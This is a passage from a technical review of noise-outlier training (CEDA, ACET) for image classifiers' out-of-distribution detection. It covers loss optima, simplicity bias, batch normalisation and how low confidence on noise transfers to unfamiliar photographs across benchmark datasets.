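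$$q_k = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{noise}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{noise}}(x)} .$$

The loss is convex in $q$, so this is the global minimum. This minimum agrees with the theorem Bitterwolf and colleagues proved in 2022, because $p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{noise}})$ is the probability that $x$ came from the labelled data.

Dividing every term by $p_{\text{noise}}(x)$ shows that the ideal prediction depends only on the class probabilities and the density ratio $r = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{noise}}(x)$. With ten classes, $\lambda = 1$ and an unambiguous label, the ideal confidence is 0.99 when $r = 100$, 0.55 when $r = 1$ and 0.11 when $r = 0.01$.

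Hein and colleagues used the maximal log confidence as the outlier loss, which has a different optimum. For an image with an unambiguous label, the expected loss is $(\lambda p_{\text{noise}} - p_{\text{in}})\log q_y$ as long as the correct class $y$ has the highest probability. The ideal confidence jumps from $1/K$ to 1 when $r$ passes $\lambda$. In practice, this difference hardly matters for noise, because almost no image is plausible under both sources.

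Uniform noise has density 1 at every possible image, so $r$ is the density of the training images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an outlier source that covers all possible images, as uniform noise does, so that the ideal prediction is defined everywhere. In principle, this should help with unknown objects, because the formula gives the uniform prediction for a photograph that the training distribution never produces.

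Training uses only sampled images, and a set of images affects the expected loss in proportion to the probability of drawing one of them. For uniform noise, the chance of coming within 0.1 of any of a quadrillion given photographs is at most about 1 in $10^{2132}$. If a network is 99.9% confident on all images in that range when it should be 10% confident, its outlier loss on those images is 5.9 too high, but its total expected loss rises by less than $10^{-2131}$. No feasible amount of training could correct such an error. Neither the labelled data nor the noise supplies photographs of unknown objects, so the loss does not determine the network's output on them.

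Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from uniform noise. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and the AUROC on uniform noise was 1.000. On seven other sets of images, the AUROC averaged 0.459, slightly worse than guessing. It varied widely between sets, which Bitterwolf and colleagues attributed to random fluctuation. This network had no classes to learn, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a classifier's confidence, but it shows that a network can solve the noise task completely without learning anything useful about other images.

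### Networks learn simple statistics first

A network could solve the noise task equally well with simple or rich features, but research on the order in which networks learn suggests that it usually relies on the simple ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, begins by learning an essentially linear classifier. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) focused on the data instead of the function. They proposed a "distributional simplicity bias", in which the network first uses the mean of each class, then the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later statistics that involve three or more pixels.

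In a mathematical analysis of a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of synthetic points, the neuron's weights first align with the difference between the class means. The weights then turn towards the best classifier that uses only means and covariances. Finally, fourth-order statistics move them towards the best possible solution.

To study deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues made several imitations of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet18 (a common convolutional network) on each, and tested each network on real CIFAR-10 photographs. As long as a network trained on an imitation does as well as one trained on the real photographs, the information missing from the imitation has probably not yet affected learning.

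| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps with the same test accuracy as real training |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one normal distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network for each class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics more accurately | About 2,000 |

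Each step used 128 images, so the first 50 steps covered only about an eighth of the training set. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. They state the general claim as a conjecture.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real photographs and tested them on altered ones at many points during training. In one test, they changed photographs of one class just enough to give them the means and covariances of another. A network that relies on these statistics should assign the altered photographs to the new class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network did so for more than 40% of them. A network that ignored the change would have done so at a rate well below the chance level of 10%.

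In another test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. To a human, the CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like their classes, but networks classified many of them "correctly" early in training. They lost this ability later, with accuracy often dropping below chance. This test measured directly that networks rely on simple statistics at first and stop relying on them when they no longer suffice, which the imitation experiments only imply.

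Noise and photographs have similar means but very different covariances. The mean is 0.5 for uniform noise, and 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 for the red, green and blue channels of CIFAR-10, according to the values that Lee and Lee used. The covariances differ because neighbouring pixels are independent in noise and strongly correlated in photographs. A network that learns covariances early can therefore recognise raw noise well before it learns about shapes.

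Smooth noise has correlated pixels, as photographs do, but it lacks their fine detail, and that difference also shows up in the covariance. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) distinguished Fourier amplitudes, which determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, from phases, which carry the higher-order structure. They trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches that combined the phases of one material with the amplitudes of the other. The network followed the amplitudes early in training and later used the phases as well. If networks treat smooth noise the same way, they will learn its unusual spectrum before its lack of edges, and may never need the edges to tell it from photographs.

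Noise with exactly the same spectrum as photographs would remove the easier cue. Ricci and colleagues proved that a single neuron with $N$ input values needs more than about $N^3$ examples to distinguish structured inputs from random ones with the same flat spectrum, using the phases alone. For a small colour image, $N^3$ is about 30 billion, while CEDA training on CIFAR-10 uses about 5 million noise images. But photographs don't have a flat spectrum, and Ricci and colleagues found that a spectrum like that of photographs greatly speeds up learning from phases, even when it is identical in both classes. They observed this in small networks and in a ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs, though their mathematical explanation is partly a conjecture. A deep network would therefore probably learn to recognise phase-scrambled photographs fairly quickly, but it would have to use higher-order structure.

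Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same order in networks that generate images. The cause is somewhat uncertain, however. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may prefer patterns that occur very often in the data, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to have simple statistics. Under both explanations, a network should separate noise outliers from photographs easily, because the independence of neighbouring pixels is a simple pattern that every raw noise image has.

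None of these studies trained a classifier on noise outliers, so the last step is an inference. In ordinary classification, a network that relies on simple statistics still makes many errors, and the remaining loss pushes it towards richer features. With noise outliers, it makes almost no errors using simple statistics. Once its predictions on noise are uniform, the gradient of the cross-entropy version is zero. The gradient of the log confidence doesn't fade like this, but near the minimum confidence it only lowers whichever logit is slightly larger than the rest, which requires no new feature. This is consistent with what Hendrycks and colleagues found when they tried noise-distorted images, whose statistical pattern the classifier "quickly memorized".

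Even photographs can have this weakness as outliers if they differ from the training images in some trivial way. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that resizing the outlier photographs with a different interpolation method was enough to cause it. The network that separated the two sources reached 100% training accuracy and the classifiers' outlier loss fell almost to zero, but what they learned did not generalize to other test images. The outliers showed real scenes with real objects, so the network probably did not use this content because an easier cue was available.

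### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, may make noise even easier to recognise. During training, it takes each filter's output, subtracts the average over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, it uses running averages from training instead of the current batch's statistics.

In CEDA, half of each batch is noise. Suppose a filter measures the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. This difference averages 0.33 on uniform noise, and suppose it averages 0.05 on photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The mixed batch then has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so after normalisation noise averages +0.63 and photographs −0.63. The ReLU that usually follows cuts off at zero, halfway between the two averages, which makes the filter a rough noise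 detector before the network has learned any threshold. Photographs of unknown objects have similar neighbour differences to photographs of familiar ones, so they fall on the same side as the training photographs.

Zada, Benou and Irani (2021), in *Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, measured how much a shared batch can disturb a network. Their aim was the opposite of CEDA's. They gave noise images ordinary class labels, mostly those of rare classes, to improve accuracy on training sets where some classes have far fewer images than others. They compared three kinds of normalisation:

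- One layer normalises noise and photographs together.
- Two separate layers each have their own statistics, scale and shift.
- Noise and photographs have separate statistics, but both use the scale and shift learned from photographs. Only photographs count towards the running averages for test time.

The table lists accuracy on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Lee and Lee repeated the experiment with their own code.

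| Normalisation | CIFAR-10, Zada and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Lee and Lee | CIFAR-100, Zada and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Lee and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 81.5% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Separate layers | 83.4% | 82.2% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| Separate statistics, shared scale and shift | 84.6% | 85.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |

With the same training schedule but no noise images, Lee and Lee reached 83.2% on CIFAR-10. In their replication, adding noise reduced accuracy when one layer normalised noise and photographs together, and reduced it less when each had its own layer. It improved accuracy only when noise and photographs had separate statistics but used the same scale and shift. Normalising them together gave the lowest accuracy in all four columns, which suggests that the two kinds of image produce very different filter outputs and that mixing them disturbs the network. Adding noise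 doesn't always reduce accuracy, since CEDA's test error on CIFAR-10 didn't change.

Batch normalisation may also help a network to take the easy route in outlier training, but this is an inference, because neither group trained for uniform predictions. It cannot be the only reason, since a plain filter with a learned threshold can also separate noise from photographs. Using separate statistics for noise and photographs would remove differences in the average and spread of each filter's output during training, which might force the network to use other cues. But at test time images are not labelled as noise or photographs, so the network has to normalise all of them with the statistics from photographs. Noise would then produce different filter outputs from those it produced in training, and the network might no longer give it low confidence.

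## Whether low confidence on one kind of noise covers other kinds

If a network recognises noise by one simple statistic, its confidence should fall only on images that share that statistic. Hein and colleagues found that CEDA lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on fresh smooth noise to the minimum of 0.100. It did the same for networks trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits), which started at 0.720 and 0.463. Testing how far the low confidence extends requires noise generated differently from the training noise.

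### Searching for noise that the network is sure about

Hein and colleagues started from new smooth noise images and searched for changes that made each network as confident as possible. As in ACET training, the search moved each pixel value in the direction that raised confidence, by at most 0.3 in total. It ran for 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training. The table gives the mean confidence on the resulting images.

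| Training images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

The CEDA network for CIFAR-10 was more confident on this optimised noise than on real test photographs, where its mean confidence was 0.946. Its AUROC was 0.032, so the noise image received higher confidence than the photograph in about 97% of pairs. A network can still get perfect results on random noise, because random sampling almost never produces the patterns that the search finds. CEDA had lowered the network's confidence on typical smooth noise, but not on every image near it.

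However, the search can shift each value by 0.3, almost twice the standard deviation of smooth noise after rescaling (about 0.16). It can also add the fine detail that smooth noise lacks. Moving every value up or down by 0.3 at random would add a pattern with a standard deviation of 0.3, slightly more than that of uniform noise. Part of CEDA's failure may therefore come from fine detail in general rather than from the optimised pattern. A test with random changes of the same size would distinguish these explanations, but Hein and colleagues do not report one.

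ACET, which trains on optimised noise, kept mean confidence at 0.112 for CIFAR-10, with test error no higher than with ordinary training.

On MNIST, CEDA was enough. One possible reason is that images of digits are mostly black, and a change of 0.3 cannot turn mid-grey noise black. The search may also have failed because the confidence has no slope to follow where a network's prediction is exactly uniform over a whole region. On CIFAR-100, the search either reached 100% confidence or made no progress, as we would expect if some starting points lay in such flat regions. A failed search therefore does not prove that there are no confident noise images nearby. For the same reason, ACET's slightly worse result on MNIST is only weak evidence of a real difference.

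### From one recipe to another

A more direct test would train on one noise recipe and measure confidence on another. Hein and colleagues report CEDA's noise results only for its own recipe and the optimised version of it, but image statistics suggest what to expect. For example, a network trained on uniform noise might become unsure when the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels exceeds 0.10, roughly halfway between the values for photographs and uniform noise.

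| Images | Mean squared neighbour difference | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth noise | 0.002 to 0.011 | High |
| Photographs | Up to about 0.04 | High |
| Permuted photographs | 0.08 to 0.125 | Depends on contrast |
| Uniform noise | 0.167 | Low |
| Gaussian noise with variance 1, clipped | 0.37 | Low |
| Two-valued noise | 0.50 | Low |

A classifier trained to have low confidence on uniform noise should also have low confidence on rougher noise, but not on smoother noise. Two-valued noise differs from photographs in the same way as uniform noise, but more strongly. The threshold separating uniform noise from photographs puts smooth noise with the photographs.

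Training on smooth noise should leave the opposite gap. Teaching a network to give low confidence when fine detail is missing should not lower its confidence on raw noise, which has more fine detail than a photograph. Detecting missing edges would not help either, because neighbouring pixels in raw noise differ so much that an edge detector would respond everywhere. Photographs lie between the two kinds of noise, so no single threshold on fine detail can reject both while accepting photographs. Training on raw and smooth noise together would give the network examples with more and less fine detail than photographs, for almost no extra work.

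These predictions apply to a network that relies on one cue, but a real network combines many cues. Some of these may be common to all noise, such as the absence of anything resembling a wheel or an ear.

Hein and colleagues come closest to a test across noise recipes in their results for ACET. They tested the ACET networks in the same way as the ordinary ones, scaling up uniform noise until the network was 99.9% confident and then clipping it to the allowed range. With a factor of 9.9, about 90% of the values become exactly 1, so the image is mostly white with coloured specks and looks nothing like smooth noise. The table shows how many of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence.

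| Training images | Ordinary: median factor | Ordinary: overconfident | ACET: median factor | ACET: overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Most rows compare rather different images, because the factor depends on the network. For example, the MNIST factor is so large that the clipped image is almost entirely white. The comparison is fairest for CIFAR-100, where both networks have the same median factor, and the overconfidence disappeared completely there. ACET's low confidence therefore carried over to at least one unfamiliar kind of synthetic image, although only about half the time on SVHN. CEDA might do worse, because its training images have none of the fine detail that ACET's search can add.

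### Noise after training on real photographs

Low confidence learned from photographs often carries over strongly to noise. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers for a few epochs with varied photographs as outliers, then tested them on Gaussian noise, two-valued noise and blobs. Each cell below gives the FPR95 before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs. They define FPR95 as the percentage of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags.

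| Classifier's training images | Gaussian noise | Two-valued noise | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.4 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4 → 0.7 | 47.6 → 0.5 | 16.2 → 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 → 12.1 | 39.0 → 17.1 | 58.0 → 12.1 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 37.1 → 9.4 | 60.4 → 13.5 | 73.7 → 0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 72.6 → 45.4 | 51.7 → 49.0 | 79.4 → 0.0 |

Even before outlier training, the same network's results differed greatly between kinds of noise, so results on one kind are a poor guide to another. For example, two-valued noise was by far the hardest kind for the CIFAR-10 network but the easiest for the CIFAR-100 network.

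Fine-tuning on photographs nearly eliminated the errors for CIFAR-10. This is probably because varied photographs share simple statistics with the training images, so the network has to rely on features of the classes to tell them apart. Noise has none of these features, so the network's confidence drops even without training on noise.

Tiny ImageNet is a clear exception. The fine-tuned network detected blobs perfectly and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of familiar images when detecting house numbers, but its detection of two-valued noise hardly improved. Training on photographs therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence on noise.

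Part of the problem was the confidence score. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored the same network's predictions by their cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, its AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 0.765 to 0.971. Confidence is the largest class probability, which omits a lot of information when there are 200 classes. Suppose two predictions both have a confidence of 0.3. One spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other 199 classes, while the other puts nearly all of it on three classes and gives each of the rest a probability of one in a million. Their cross-entropies to uniform are 5.6 and 13.6, compared with a minimum of 5.3. The network had evidently learned to spread its probabilities more evenly on noise, but this did not reliably lower the largest one.

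Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving more weight to hard outliers, meaning those on which the network was still too confident. This improved detection of the hardest test images but made noise slightly harder to detect. Hard outliers apparently can't fully replace easy ones, so training mostly on outliers that resemble the training data can leave the network too confident on images far from it.

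Large differences between kinds of noise also occur outside classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is, on CIFAR-10. It perfectly separated Gaussian noise from photographs, but its AUROC on two-valued noise was 0.442, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning with photographs as outliers raised this only to 0.565.

### Black, white and grey images

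Some of the simplest synthetic images contain no noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues include 17 kinds of synthetic image in their unit tests, with 400 examples of each in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet photographs. A detector fails the test for one kind if it accepts more than 10% of those images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average over many kinds of image could hide a complete failure on one.

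They combined 26 networks with a range of detection methods. Some methods use only the network's outputs, such as its confidence, while others use the features in the layer before the logits. For example, the Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, adjusting for the spread of the features, and ViM combines the features with the logits. The table gives the percentage of single-colour images that some of these detectors accepted. ConvNext is a convolutional network, and "pretrained" means that the network was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

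| Network and method | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained vision transformer, confidence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, ViM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 0.5 |
| ConvNext, confidence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNext, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pretrained ConvNext, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.8 |
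| Pretrained ConvNext, ViM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 |

Even among single-colour images, good results on most did not extend to every colour. The pretrained ConvNext with Mahalanobis distance rejected 97.2% of them but accepted every black one.

ViM, the Mahalanobis method and its variant relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although they were often among the best methods on photographs. Methods based on the angle between feature vectors did much better, with several failures on only 7 networks. Confidence passed all the single-colour tests in the table, but in another unit test using confidence, the ConvNext without pretraining accepted 60.5% of the images.

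Passing the tests did not guarantee success on photographs either. The pretrained vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance was the best detector overall on photographs and accepted none of the single-colour images, but it accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of those of donuts, which it confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not train these networks on noise outliers, so the results concern ordinary classifiers and how to test them.

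### Low confidence on noise without noise training

A network can also become less confident on noise without training on noise or any other outliers. Mixup training blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. *On Mixup Training* compares mixup with ordinary training on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The test images were Gaussian noise and photographs from ImageNet classes absent from training.

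| Method | AUROC on Gaussian noise | AUROC on unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Mixup | 0.959 | 0.833 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.706 | 0.789 |

Mixup improved AUROC by 0.227 on noise but by only 0.027 on photographs of unfamiliar classes. These results come from a single architecture, but they show that a large improvement on noise can come with a very small one on photographs, even when the network could not have memorised how the noise was generated.

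Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, chosen after training so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar images. It lowered confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which made the two harder to separate.

In another experiment, *On Mixup Training* adds a random pattern of increasing strength to photographs. As the images moved further from the training data, the ordinary network's confidence fell and then quickly recovered, while the mixup network's confidence declined gradually. Training on blended labels probably makes the network lower its confidence as the evidence for a class weakens. Noise contains very little such evidence, but a photograph of an unfamiliar animal may still contain plenty, such as fur, legs or a grassy background.

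Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, report a similar pattern for a classifier that compares an image's features with one learned prototype per class. The features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and training on CIFAR-100 included no noise. AUROC was 0.902 on uniform noise, 0.847 on house numbers and 0.687 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper is inconsistent in places. For example, it ranks the 0.847 on house numbers behind a competitor's 0.831. Ray and Srivastava also found that Mahalanobis distance detected uniform noise better than their own method. However, when Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same kind of distance with ConvNext, it accepted every black image.

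## Whether noise training lowers confidence on real images of unknown things

Low confidence on noise is mainly useful if it extends to photographs of things the network never learned. Hein and colleagues tested CEDA on fifteen combinations of training images and unfamiliar real images. The network's confidence fell almost to the minimum in some combinations and hardly changed in others.

### Fifteen combinations of training and test images

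Hein and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and a deeper residual network (ResNet) on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained every network for 100 epochs on randomly cropped images, and also mirrored the CIFAR images at random. The ordinary networks and the CEDA networks both used weight decay, which penalises large weights and reduces overconfidence by itself, so CEDA was compared with a fairly strong baseline.

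The colour networks then classified images from the other colour sets, classrooms from LSUN (a large collection of scene photographs), and a subset of ImageNet that excludes classes resembling those in CIFAR-10. The MNIST network classified handwritten letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes and shoes). None of these images was used in training the network that classified it, and the settings were the same for every test set.

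The table gives mean confidence and AUROC. The middle column gives CEDA's reduction in confidence as a percentage of the largest possible reduction, which would lower the mean to $1/K$.

| Training images | Test images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, CEDA | Share of possible reduction | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.105 | 99% | 0.996 | 1.000 |
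| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.373 | 51% | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 5% | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 58% | 0.945 | 0.984 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 32% | 0.935 | 0.959 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 29% | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 0.725 | 0.574 | 24% | 0.939 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 68% | 0.850 | 0.978 |
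| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.757 | 0.749 | 1% | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | under 1% | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | under 1% | 0.872 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 50% | 0.710 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 0.531 | 0.504 | 5% | 0.744 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 2% | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 0.592 | 0.581 | 2% | 0.690 | 0.678 |

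Mean confidence on the unfamiliar images fell in all fifteen rows, but AUROC rose in only ten. AUROC can fail to rise because CEDA also made the networks slightly less confident on familiar images. For example, the CIFAR-100 network's mean confidence fell by 0.017 on its own test photographs (from 0.751 to 0.734), but by only 0.013 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.011 on classrooms, so these unfamiliar images became slightly harder to separate from the familiar ones.

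The contrast is largest for the network trained on CIFAR-10. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, the ordinary network also accepted 78% of the house numbers, while the network trained with CEDA accepted 15%. Both networks accepted 72% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. The measured benefit of noise outliers therefore depends heavily on which unknown images are used for testing.

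ACET's optimised noise made this contrast slightly larger. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell further, to 0.263, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764, the same as with ordinary training. The optimised noise did lower the SVHN network's confidence on photographs, from 0.364 with CEDA to 0.148 on classrooms and from 0.574 to 0.368 on ImageNet.

Hein and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no repeated runs. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights would differ a little, so a change of 0.003 is indistinguishable from no change. The fall from 0.800 to 0.327 is far too large to dismiss as random variation, but a single run can't show how reliably it happens.

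### What an average can hide

Many papers on OOD detection average their results over several test sets. The next table does this for the CIFAR-10 network, with three choices of test sets. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images that the network accepts.

| Test sets in the average | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CEDA | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four real sets | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.716 | 0.563 |
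| The three without SVHN | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| All four real sets and smooth noise | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.736 | 0.450 |

The networks are the same in every row, but CEDA is moderately helpful in the first, slightly harmful in the second and very helpful in the third. In the first row, house numbers account for all of the improvement in AUROC and 97% of the reduction in mean confidence. The median change in AUROC over the four real sets is slightly negative (−0.0055) because a median gives little weight to one exceptional set.

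*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) is mostly about networks that average over many possible weights, but it also reports results for an ordinary network trained with the cross-entropy outlier loss, using smooth noise as outliers. For CIFAR-10, this network's average FPR95 over six test sets, including noise, was 31.0%, compared with 52.4% without outliers. This looks like strong evidence that noise training helps with unfamiliar images in general.

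Two of the six sets are synthetic, however. One is uniform noise, and the other is smooth noise made by the same recipe as the training outliers. Without outlier training, the six FPR95 values were:

| Test images | FPR95 without outliers |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 34.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, converted to three colour channels | 42.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% |
| Smooth noise | 35.1% |
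| Uniform noise | 87.7% |

The average FPR95 of 31.0% over six sets does not show how much training on smooth noise improved the network on photographs, because very different results on the four real sets could produce it. The six values total 186 percentage points. If FPR95 fell to zero on both synthetic sets, the real sets would average 46.5%, compared with 47.9% before, and almost all of the improvement would be on the synthetic sets. If it fell to zero only on smooth noise and stayed at 87.7% on uniform noise, the real sets would average 24.6%, about half their earlier value. This second case is possible because low confidence on smooth noise need not extend to raw noise.

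### Why house numbers might be an exception

Hein and colleagues remark that confidence is harder to reduce on test images that are more similar in structure to the training images, such as letters for the MNIST network and classrooms for the CIFAR-10 network. A classroom has little in common with a frog or a truck, so "structure" cannot mean content. A more specific hypothesis is that noise training lowers confidence on images that differ from the training images in simple statistics, such as contrast or smoothness, but not on images that differ only in what they show.

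This would follow if the network treated any image with fine detail below some cut-off as smooth noise. Suppose, using invented values, that a measure of fine detail averages 1.0 for CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.5 for house numbers and 0.1 for smooth noise. With a cut-off at 0.7, the network would have low confidence on house numbers as well as noise. Its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs would stay high because they have about as much detail as those in CIFAR-10.

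Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) compared SVHN's house numbers with CIFAR-10 in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, a study of models that estimate how probable an image is. Their figures help check whether house numbers are closer to smooth noise in such statistics. The two sets had similar mean pixel values, but SVHN's pixels varied less from image to image. The variances, summed over all 1,024 pixel positions, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's red, green and blue channels, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's.

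These sums correspond to a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.23 per pixel for SVHN and 0.24 to 0.26 for CIFAR-10. The SVHN images vary only about 9% less, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in confidence. The measure is also imperfect because it mixes the contrast within each image with differences in brightness between images. A set of plain grey squares of different brightness would have a high variance, although no square has any contrast.

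File-size estimates from Glow, one of the generative models, are better evidence that house numbers are smoother. Glow estimates how many bits a lossless file would need for each colour value of an image. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, then tested each on new images from its own set. The CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per value and the house numbers 2.06, or about 1,330 and 790 bytes for a whole image of 32 × 32 pixels. Even the copy trained on CIFAR-10 needed only 2.39 bits per value for house numbers, so it assigned them a higher probability than CIFAR-10 photographs.

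Smooth images need few bits because each pixel largely predicts its neighbours. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour images needed the fewest, 0.59 bits per value. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that generative models assigned higher probabilities the more the images were simplified, and that a measure of complexity based on file compression accounted for most of the variation in those probabilities. House numbers therefore probably have less fine detail than CIFAR-10 photographs, as smooth noise does.

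The link to CEDA is still an inference, since none of these papers measured both detail and CEDA's confidence on the same images. Blurring CIFAR-100 photographs in small steps would test it directly. If missing detail causes the low confidence on house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence should fall towards 0.327 as the photographs become as smooth as the house numbers, and it should fall much less in a network trained without noise. The result might depend on image size. All fifteen combinations used images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, and at 32 × 32 the method used to shrink a photograph greatly affects its finest detail.

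Differences in simple statistics are also consistent with the other networks' results, to varying degrees. Digits in MNIST are thin bright strokes on a black background, while smooth noise fills the whole image with grey. CEDA achieved 99% of the possible reduction in confidence on greyscale photographs, which also fill the image. It achieved 51% on clothes and shoes, which leave some of the background black, and only 5% on letters, which have the same strokes and background as digits. Letters are a poor test, though, because some have the same shape as a digit, and high confidence on a handwritten O that looks like a zero is hardly a mistake.

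The explanation based on fine detail does not fit the SVHN network. CIFAR photographs have more detail than house numbers, whereas smooth noise has less, so a simple cut-off on detail would leave the network's confidence on CIFAR high. CEDA still achieved about 30% of the possible reduction on both CIFAR sets and 58% on classrooms. Perhaps house numbers are already so smooth that missing detail is a less reliable sign of noise, and the network has to rely more on whether an image contains the strokes of a digit. Classrooms contain few or no digits. If this is right, noise outliers may help more when all the classes share something specific that unfamiliar images lack. The CIFAR-10 classes have much less in common, since they include animals and vehicles in many settings.

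### The same training in later networks

Tang, Miao and colleagues (2021) proposed a different kind of training outlier in *CODEs* and compared it with several existing methods, including CEDA. They used LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the colour datasets. Each cell in the table gives the mean confidence with ordinary training, then with CEDA.

| Training images | Test images | Hein and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
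|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 → 0.327 | 0.734 → 0.725 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 → 0.761 | 0.795 → 0.805 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.738 → 0.735 | 0.734 → 0.752 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 → 0.290 | 0.612 → 0.579 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 → 0.547 | 0.521 → 0.552 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 0.592 → 0.581 | 0.532 → 0.514 |
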